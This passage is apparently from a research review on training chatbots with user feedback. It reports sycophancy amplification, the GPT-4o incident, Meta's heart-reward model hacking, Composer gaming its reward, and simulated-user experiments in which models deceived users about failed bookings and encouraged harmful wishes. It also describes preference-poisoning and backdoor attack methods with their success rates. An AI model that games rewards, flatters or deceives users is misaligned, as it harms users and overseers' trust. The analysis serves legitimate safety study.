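*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) is the closest field test that compares users' ratings with their behaviour. It used logs from eBay, which translated English product titles into Spanish. Shoppers could hover over a title to see the original and rate the translation from one to five stars. They gave about 148,000 ratings to 69,412 titles, and half of the titles had five stars.

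When three expert bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the translations again, their average scores had almost no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). The researchers point out that shoppers might be rating the product, the photograph or the whole purchase, or deliberately giving false ratings. But the experts also barely agreed with one another (kappa 0.12). Shoppers gave one translated title, for a packet of bean seeds, a single star, while the experts gave it 4.66 on average. The shoppers may have had good reason for the low rating, because the translation had left "Bean Bush" in English and moved the word "King" from the purple variety to the green one.

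The training results are therefore more informative than the correlation. Training directly on the star ratings did not improve the translations, and training on the same ratings randomly reassigned to other translations gave practically the same score.

The researchers also used shoppers' searches as feedback. A shopper typed a query in Spanish, eBay translated it into English to find products, and the shopper clicked on a product title that had been translated into Spanish. If the shopper had searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and the title called the lock a "cerradura", the translation had missed the shopper's word. The researchers rewarded the model for using words from the query in the titles that shoppers had clicked on.

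| What the model learned from | Translation quality (BLEU) | Query words in titles |
|---|---|---|
| No eBay titles | 28.38 | 45.96% |
| Titles with five stars | 34.35 | not given |
| The same number of titles, chosen at random | 34.16 | not given |
| All rated titles, ignoring the stars | 34.47 | 62.92% |
| All titles from searches, without the query reward | 34.39 | 63.21% |
| Titles from searches, with the query reward | 34.52 | 68.12% |

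BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Nearly all of the improvement came from showing the model product titles, which were new to it. Choosing the five-star titles made no clear difference. The search signal added about five percentage points of matching words but only 0.13 points of BLEU. The gain in matching words is less impressive than it looks, because the model was tested on the same kind of match it was trained to produce.

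Kreutzer and colleagues showed that users' behaviour can be more useful than their opinions when it reveals what they are trying to get. An edit to an email has the same advantage. A click on a chatbot's copy button is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show what the user wanted as specifically as the search word "candado" did. Don-Yehiya and colleagues later found a pattern in chatbot training similar to the one with star ratings. They trained a model on answers that users had praised, but training on randomly chosen conversations gave most of the same benefit.

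### When the correction is wrong

Editing a text takes more effort than giving it a star rating, but editors can introduce errors. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (Minder, Mestivier and Kübler, 2026), 16 experts in language technology and a group of four translators corrected machine translations of scientific abstracts from English into French. The experts had been encouraged to work on their own publications, so they knew what the text should say. Even so, 6.8% of the items annotated in the experts' versions were correct machine translations that the editor had made wrong. For the translators, the figure was 6.0%. Both figures are shares of the annotated items, not of all the text.

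People also change text that needs no change. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) found that editors often rewrote translations that were already adequate. Ten paid participants, mostly translation students, worked on German translations of TED talks. They marked nothing in 26.2% of the sentences when they only had to mark errors, but left only 0.29% (three sentences) unchanged when they had to make corrections. A chatbot user with an email to send has less reason to make unnecessary changes than someone hired to correct text, so the rate in a real product is probably lower.

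The same editors also missed errors in the text they kept. The translation system had changed the software name "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the editors left the wrong name in while attending to more obvious faults.

On balance, though, the edits improved the translations, bringing them closer to the reference versions. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) also found that human editing reduced the total number of translation errors. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler found that people agreed more about how much of a sentence to correct (an alpha of 0.54) than about how much of it to mark as wrong (0.20). A provider can reasonably assume that an edit is usually an improvement, but not that every changed word was wrong.

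Factual questions allow a more direct check because they have right answers. In *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), paid participants used a chatbot to answer test questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, with a bonus of ten cents for each correct answer. GPT-4o had answered some of these questions correctly in all 50 attempts without a user. More than 300 conversations about those questions still ended with the participant submitting a wrong answer. In 36% of those conversations, GPT-4o had given the participant the right answer.

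In a real product, such a person might well click thumbs-down on a correct answer or tell the model to change it. But the 36% is a share of failed conversations, not the rate at which people reject correct answers. In most of the other failures, the participant had asked a different or incomplete question and GPT-4o had given no clear answer. Participants also caught some of the chatbots' mistakes, especially those of a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. Chang and colleagues found that after using a chatbot, participants corrected 54% of the answers they had got wrong on their own and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

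### Volunteers and paid workers

In public datasets, companies and volunteer projects divide the work of producing conversations very differently. Chiang and colleagues count 143 people behind Anthropic's 338,704 conversations, an average of nearly 2,400 each. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, had 66,497 conversations from 13,500 people in 35 languages, or about five each. Arena had fewer than three per person.

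With 143 workers, one person's habits can noticeably affect the data, but the company can train that person and check the work. A volunteer's odd taste has little effect on its own, and volunteers bring more languages and a wider range of requests, but the organiser usually knows far less about them. These counts don't show which group judges answers better. Paying people doesn't guarantee good judgement, since the participants who agreed with only 56.1% of Anthropic's labels were paid, and so were the crowd workers who overrated empathy.

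### How much random error training can tolerate

Preference training copes surprisingly well with random mistakes. Suppose a fraction $p$ of people would prefer answer A to answer B, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all labels is then flipped at random. The share of labels that favour A becomes $p'$, where

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Randomly flipping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels shrinks the majority but does not reverse it while $\varepsilon$ is below one half. If 80% of users prefer A and 20% of the labels flip, A still gets 68% of the labels. However, detecting a small majority as reliably as with no flips takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, which is about 2.8 times as many with 20% flipped, 25 times with 40% and 100 times with 45%.

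Experiments also show that additional label errors do more damage when errors are already common. For *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), Gao, Alon and Metzler treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, flipped a chosen share of them, and trained a smaller model on the result with DPO. Below 30% false labels, another ten percentage points of error lowered the trained model's win rate over its starting version by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model somewhat at 45% but made it worse at 50%, where the labels contained no information.

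The results in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) broadly agree with those of the study above, though they look more impressive at first. A reward model scored 0.804 on a standard test after training on data in which a quarter of the labels were random, 0.757 when half were random, and 0.532 when all were. In a choice between two answers, a random label is right about half the time, so making 50% of the labels random makes only about 25% of them false.

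Developers have relied for years on training's tolerance of wrong labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler estimate that 20–40% of the preference pairs used in training are wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of labels in the preference dataset HH-RLHF that a model disputed, and a chatbot trained on the reversed labels did better than one trained on the originals.

Even honest mistakes can harm a reward model if there are enough of them. When Wu flipped 10% of the labels, a reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, which a developer could easily miss. But in the smaller of the two models tested, flipping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of good and bad answers. The model also relied more on length as errors increased. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped.

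It also matters which labels are false. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on the clearest comparisons, most of the signal survived, but reversing the 30% on the closest comparisons nearly destroyed it. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that real disagreement clusters in difficult cases. But people who can't decide between two answers choose the wrong one only about half the time. Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which is closer to a shared bias or an attack than to ordinary confusion.

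Coordinated false labels do not cancel out as random errors tend to, because they all point the same way and an attacker can concentrate them where honest labels are scarce. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 preference pairs, of which 200 concern a particular airline. If 0.3% of all labels were false at random, on average fewer than one of those 200 would be affected. An attacker who added 300 false pairs about the airline would produce almost the same overall poison rate, but those pairs would make up 60% of the data about the airline and reverse the majority. The pairs on other subjects would dilute the attack very little, and the model's average accuracy would hardly change.

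Methods designed for random errors don't solve the problem of errors concentrated on one subject. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects the DPO loss for labels that flip at a known rate, but a single rate can't describe a dataset that is accurate almost everywhere and mostly false on one subject. Concentrated errors can do damage even without an attacker, as the few hundred mislabelled complaints about refusals in Peng and colleagues' data did.

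## What happens when a model is trained to please its users?

Feedback can make a model worse even when every user is sincere. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer when they read it, which may be well before they find out whether it was true. Suppose the user waiting for Marta's delivery believes that any late order earns a refund, although the contract doesn't say so, and asks the chatbot for an email demanding one. A reply that calls this a strong position will probably get a better rating than one that points out the mistake. The rating is already in the log when Marta's answer settles the matter. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct them.

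### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. They start from the result behind DPO, that the best model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. In a simple case, the starting model agrees with a user's false claim with probability $p$, and every agreeing answer scores $\Delta$ points more than every correcting one. After training, the probability of agreement is

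$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta} + (1-p)}.$$

If the model starts out agreeing with the refund claim 30% of the time, and $\Delta$ and $\beta$ are both 1, training raises the figure to 54%. Halving $\beta$, which lets the model move further from its starting point, raises the figure to 76% instead. A model that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time reaches just 2.7% with $\beta$ at 1, so the damage is greatest where the model was unsure. If the scores favour correction, $\Delta$ is negative and the same training makes the model less sycophantic.

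Real scores vary from reply to reply. Shapira and colleagues show that gentle training makes a model more sycophantic if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones, and less sycophantic if they score lower. Under strong training, however, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can increase sycophancy even when correcting replies have the higher average. To see how often scores favour agreement, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the top-scoring reply from a larger batch made sycophancy more common, and on the others it made sycophancy rarer.

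The researchers also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answer, because people with a mistaken belief tend to like answers that agree with it. In a chat product, the same person normally does both, but the researchers did not test the conjecture.

People's recorded preferences lean only slightly towards agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how strongly answers in three preference datasets validated the user. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 28% of comparisons and less agreeable in 20%; the rest were ties. The gap was slightly larger in HH-RLHF and almost zero in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement.

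One worrying exception is that when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured it. This fits the conjecture, since Arena's voters rate replies to their own prompts, but the datasets differ in many other ways. Rating data may not be the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence of it in models that had only been pretrained, but also a failure to find it in OpenAI's base models.

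In Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rarer than one in a thousand. But in the feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm. Some users sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These ratings are observational, and people who want validation may rate conversations generously in general.

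*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made them less willing to take responsibility. According to the abstract of the study's 2025 preprint, it also made them trust the chatbot more. A provider that watched only ratings might mistake such a change for an improvement.

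### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test that Bloomberg reported, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and it wrote them.

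By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

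In that first explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On 2 May it gave a more detailed one. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

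For example, suppose a correction scores one point higher than agreement on the primary signal but two points lower on user ratings. If ratings make up a quarter of the total reward, the correction still scores a quarter of a point higher overall. If they make up half, agreement scores half a point higher, although neither signal has changed.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those required before a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small group with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model despite these concerns because users had responded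 well, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. These measure approval, so they would improve if training had made the model better at winning approval.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a test with the rating signal removed. The incident is therefore good evidence that approval metrics can hide sycophancy, but weaker evidence that the ratings caused it. OpenAI also said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. Memory is therefore a plausible contributor.

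MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* suggested that a change in the system prompt might have caused the sycophancy, but OpenAI's accounts mention the system prompt only as part of the fix. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took OpenAI's second account to mean that the company had added a reward based on thumbs ratings for the first time, and called any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI did not say it was the first time, and its earlier post describes such ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models.

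OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour or personality block a launch even when A/B tests look good, to add sycophancy tests, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned to try some models with volunteers first and to announce small updates and their known limitations. It said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight when collecting and using feedback. OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop training on ratings.

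### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta published a comparison in which only the weight of the user signal changed. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used as their signal the heart that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week, and this association was stronger than the one for thumbs-up.

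They trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of which had hearts, to predict whether an answer would receive a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also tended to give proper refusals lower scores, a problem that Peng and colleagues also found.

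The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
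| Unsafe answers in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 more hearts per million answers. The smaller increase, 9.7%, was only just significant, and it is less certain than it looks. Han and colleagues assigned users to versions at random but calculated significance as if every prompt were independent, even though one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

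The last row of the table shows reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. Users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The trained models began closing conversations, and they asked about half as many follow-up questions. With the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still in the conversation. Han and colleagues report no visible hacking at the lower weight, although the share of goodbyes nearly tripled.

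The model's tone also became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Controlling for length is a sensible precaution with ratings, but it did not prevent the change in tone because answers hardly changed in length. A warmer tone may also reduce accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warmth training raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on the original prompts and by 11 points when the prompt included a user's mistaken belief. Meta's experiment did not test whether its cheerful models made more factual errors.

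### When a few users reward harm

Averages can also hide a model that behaves differently with different people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In each round, the model talked to these users, and the researchers used KTO to train it on the best- and worst-rated conversations before the next round. In four settings, the simulated users rewarded something they shouldn't have.

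| Setting | What won approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip | No mention of a failed booking | Say the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

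The model had already been through safety training and behaved well at the start, apart from some of its advice on risky choices. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds.

Not every user rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to encourage harmful wishes in those users and gave everyone else proper advice. The 2% had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model learned to treat them differently even without those clues. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor. The trigger is the type of user, and the backdoor arose from training without an attacker.

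Standard benchmarks mostly failed to detect the change. Even when all users rewarded harmful behaviour, sycophancy and toxicity scores often stayed about the same, and in the 2% experiment they matched the original model's. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved some benchmark scores. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model then learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

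The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harm. It can't show how many real users do so, because the researchers wrote that behaviour into the simulation. Real feedback is also much sparser. If 2% of the 100,000 hearts in Meta's training data came from vulnerable users, that would be about 2,000 hearts, spread over many subjects. It is unknown whether that is enough for a model to single these users out.

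Williams and colleagues found similar problems in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models. In the closest later test, Bhattacharjee and colleagues replaced users with an automated judge. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on rewards from a language model instructed either to emphasise or to play down values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasised these values. The effect was modest, and the researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to favour sycophancy. Still, a provider that replaces users with an automated judge may reintroduce the same bias through the judge's instructions.

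### Training on what programmers do

The company Cursor makes a code editor and trains its models on how programmers respond to them. The results below are its own claims, and no outside group has checked them. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next change. Pressing the Tab key accepts the suggestion. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

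$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. Without the penalty, the reward would favour showing as many suggestions as possible.

The method needs reactions to the current model, since reactions to an older one give a misleading estimate of how to improve the current one. Cursor therefore releases a new version and collects data for the next step within about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) suggests that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the accepted code was better.

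Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, say a full cycle takes about five hours, including automatic tests before release. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The post, which AI Beat discussed in *the agent learns to dodge* (March 2026), gives no sample sizes or margins of error and doesn't specify whether the figures are relative changes or percentage points.

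Cursor's model, Composer, learned two ways to avoid penalties in training. One was to send broken requests on tasks where it was likely to fail. Composer has to send a correctly formed request to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally threw away examples with invalid requests, so those examples couldn't lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken requests as failures.

The other problem was that the share of Composer's responses with edits began to fall steeply. Part of the reward depended on the code that Composer changed, so Composer could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking the user a question instead. Some questions are useful, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward.

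Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than simulated tests because they are trying to get something done. This is persuasive for code that fails in front of the programmer, but less so for a security flaw discovered months later, since Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They also say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but the two failures happened because the reward didn't capture that.

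### Would edits be safer than ratings?

No published experiment has trained one model on edits and another on ratings of the same answers, then compared how sycophantic they became. Models learned to game both Meta's hearts and Cursor's edit-based signals, but the products, users and rewards were too different to show which signal is safer. The case for edits therefore rests mostly on reasoning rather than direct evidence, and it depends on how a provider uses them.

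Supervised fine-tuning on edited text teaches the model to write what a person approved for use. If a draft email to Marta opens with three sentences praising the user's patience, the user will probably delete them before sending it, which shows exactly what was wrong. A rating of the same draft might instead reflect how much the user enjoyed the praise. Fine-tuning on the corrected email also doesn't reward the model for making the user feel good.

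That protection weakens when a provider bases a reward on the amount of editing, since the model can then score well by asking questions instead of writing. Composer's questions are evidence that this avoidance happens in practice. A persuasive draft can also discourage users from making corrections they should make.

Edits also don't protect against the user's own mistakes. If the chatbot leaves out the refund demand, the user who believes in it may add it, and fine-tuning would then teach the model the user's error word for word. When people ask for advice or comfort, they usually have no reason to edit the reply. At Meta, hearts rose most in these conversations, and OpenAI said after the GPT-4o incident that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. In such conversations, a provider may have little feedback except ratings and the user's next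 message.

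## Can false ratings change what a model says?

Ratings look like a poor way to sabotage a model. A user who can only click thumbs up or thumbs down cannot write the answers that the provider trains on, and honest ratings should far outnumber false ones. Researchers have also tended to think that preference training changes a model's tone or caution but not the facts it has learned.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested these assumptions with an attacker who has no more power than any other user. The attacker can type prompts and rate answers, but cannot write the answers or alter the rest of the data or the training process.

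### Approving one answer out of two

Suppose an attacker wants a chatbot to tell people that Marta's company has gone bankrupt. The model never makes this claim in its ordinary answers, so the attacker has no chance to approve it. In the experiment, the attacker wrote a prompt that contained a false statement and a harmless one, and that made the model repeat sometimes one and sometimes the other. The attacker then approved the false statement and disapproved of the harmless one. Such a rating is not unusual in itself, though anyone who read the prompt would probably wonder about it.

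The attack needs answers that vary. To see roughly why, imagine that the model has only these two answers and gives the false one with probability $p$. The false answer turns up a fraction $p$ of the time, and approving it moves the model less the surer the model already is, in proportion to $1-p$. Disapproving of the harmless answer works out the same way, so the average push per rating is proportional to

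$$p(1-p).$$

This is largest, at 0.25, when the model gives each answer half the time. When $p$ is 1% or 99%, the push is about 25 times weaker. When training begins, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the log-ratio in the KTO loss is zero for every answer to every prompt. The even split between the answers therefore seems a better explanation than the one Hillel and colleagues also give, that their choice of prompts keeps this ratio near zero at the start.

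Given these prompts, GPT-5 gave the false statement in 43% of 150 tries, Qwen 2.5-7B in 47% of its answers and Zephyr-7B-beta in 68%. The researchers didn't train GPT-5; they tested it only to see whether a stronger model would respond in the same way.

The change also has to carry over from this contrived prompt to the plain questions that other people ask. The stronger version of the attack added such a question to the prompt so that training would link the question to the approved statement.

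### What 200 poisoned examples did

The researchers got their main results by training Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters, with KTO on 2,000 examples. A tenth were poisoned, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, which stood in for honest users. The attacker tried to make the model do one of three things: describe an invented animal, the "wag", as real; repeat false financial news, such as a one-day fall of 9% in the S&P 500 share index; or write code that skips a check protecting a connection from interception.

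| Attacker's aim | Model picks the false or unsafe option out of two | Model produces it in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 51%, or 65% with the stronger version (5% before training) | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before training) | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

A model guessing between two options would pick the false one half the time. The 51% for the animal therefore shows that the model had lost its strong preference for the true answer, but not that it had adopted the false one. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the 65% and 81%. Scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, stayed about the same, so a provider that watched only such benchmarks would not have noticed the attack.

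The researchers then varied the amounts of false news and ordinary feedback. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, or about 1%, the model still picked the false news 73% of the time. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The next section describes the same pattern for poisoned documents. Hillel and colleagues suggest that false ratings on one subject all push the model the same way, while honest ratings on other subjects push it in unrelated directions and so don't cancel the false ones.

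Like the airline example, this weakens the argument that honest users will drown out the false ratings, but doesn't refute it. The honest majority of the experiment's data was general feedback, so the experiment can't show what happens when many people rate the same subject truthfully, or whether 100 examples would be enough in a much larger dataset. Meta trained its reward model for predicting hearts on a million examples, a hundred times as many as the largest dataset in the experiment.

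The model already picked the false headline 34% of the time before the attack, which probably made the attack easier, since a model that almost never picks it would need more pushing. The researchers instead consider their result conservative, because the attack had to overcome a model that was already unreliable on such questions.

### Picking a false statement and writing one

The attack mostly failed on open questions, such as what a wag is or how the markets are doing. Other users ask a chatbot questions like these and rarely ask it to choose between two statements. The researchers tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples with poison rates of 10%, 30% and 40%. When asked about invented facts and false news, the model went back to the kind of answer it had given before, even with 2,000 poisoned examples, the largest number in these sets. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples,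 half of them poisoned, the false claims appeared in 16% of answers, but an ordinary user is unlikely to be able to supply half of a provider's feedback.

KTO can teach the same model an invented fact. When the researchers put false answers to plain questions directly into the data, again as 10% of 2,000 examples, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of open-ended answers. The same number of poisoned examples had no clear effect when the false answers followed the attacker's contrived prompts. A user who can only rate answers has to rely on the model to generalise from those prompts, which it seldom did for facts.

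The two tests give different results partly because one measures which sentence a model prefers and the other measures what it writes. Suppose training leaves a model with a probability of 0.2% for a false sentence and 0.1% for the true one. Asked to choose between them, it would pick the false one, but it would write that sentence only about once in 500 answers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar pattern after DPO training with 10% of the pairs poisoned. The attack was meant to make models express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. On new prompts, the trained models' preference for the poisoned answers carried over only partly to what they wrote.

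The insecure code is the more worrying result, because it appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions with just 200 poisoned examples. Programmers may also overlook the flaw, since the code still runs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it contradict what it has learned. A model trained on public code has probably seen many programs that skip this check, but it has no such material on wags.

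The attack was much less effective under DPO than under KTO. Using the same prompts and poison rate, the researchers report 11% for the multiple-choice test on invented animals and 5% for open-ended answers. It isn't clear whether the 11% is the final rate or the rise over the untrained model, but either way it is far below the 65% for KTO. The paper calls the effects comparable, which is hard to accept. The results suggest that the weakness is not unique to KTO, but a provider's choice of training method could make a large difference to how well such an attack works.

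In this study, a program assembled the training examples and assigned the ratings, so no one actually clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers checked separately that models would produce the false statements. They trained open models, not a commercial product. A commercial provider might discard such strange prompts before training, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't evaluate safeguards of this kind. They say they have contacted major providers about the problem.

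### Attackers who can do more than rate

Other experiments on poisoned preferences report stronger effects from smaller shares of the data, but they also give the attacker more power. In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker adds complete preference pairs, including the answers, to a public dataset. A developer then uses the dataset for both supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training. The attacker wants the finished chatbot to mention a particular company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably.

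A language model wrote the poisoned answers to resemble good answers in the original data. The poisoned pairs made up 1% of one dataset, taken from Reddit, and about 5% of the other, a part of HH-RLHF. Both poisoned reward models judged ordinary pairs about as accurately as clean reward models did. But on HH-RLHF, when the attacker's answer was compared with the one people had originally chosen, the poisoned reward models preferred the attacker's answer 88% of the time on average. A clean reward model did so 22% of the time.

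The researchers then had the chat model write 32 answers to each prompt, kept the answer with the highest reward and trained the model on it. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attacks had succeeded. An attack counted as successful if the desired kind of mention became steadily more common and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve attempts to plant praise, the model included it in its answers to at least 95% of the test prompts, even where it was irrelevant. People might notice an attack that successful, for example if a chatbot praised Coca-Cola in an email about a late delivery.

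These results also help to explain why Hillel and colleagues had trouble planting facts. A reward model can make a rare answer common, but it can't select an answer that the chat model never writes. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that the attack succeeded whenever the model, after supervised fine-tuning, already produced the desired kind of mention in more than 5.3% of its answers. They infer that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably need the clean model to produce the mention about that often. This is plausible because, if each of the 32 answers has a 5.3% chance of containing the mention, at least one will contain it for about 83% of prompts, and the poisoned reward model can then pick it out. If the chance is 0.1%, this happens for only about 3% of prompts.

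*RLHFPoison* (2023) describes an earlier attack that flipped selected labels so that the reward model would favour longer answers. The attack assumed access to the entire preference dataset but, according to the paper, was less effective because it worked only through the reward model.

DPO trains the chat model on the pairs, so false labels affect it directly. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* with an attacker who flips the labels on existing pairs but doesn't write the answers. They used 42,537 pairs from HH-RLHF meant to make models harmless. Their best-known finding is that poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 pairs, is enough to make the trained model give harmful answers.

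That figure assumes that the attacker can also add a trigger to the poisoned prompts, which creates a backdoor, and choose the most influential pairs using a model already trained on the clean data. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the resulting answers on a scale from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, Llama 2 7B scored 3.42 with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned in this way and 3.43 with 4% poisoned at random. Selecting the pairs therefore let the attacker reach nearly the same score with about one-eighth as many poisoned pairs. When only 0.1% of the pairs were poisoned, selection made no difference.

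Without a trigger, the attack needed far more data. Flipping 25% of the labels, carefully selected, had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. A chatbot user can put a trigger in a prompt but can't search the provider's data for influential pairs. Using a different model to find them may not help much, because the most influential pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B. The 0.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many false ratings an ordinary user would need. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that a lower $\beta$ made the model easier to poison.

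Rando and Tramèr had earlier shown that poisoned human feedback could plant a backdoor through RLHF with a reward model, but according to Pathmanathan and colleagues, this required poisoning several per cent of the data.

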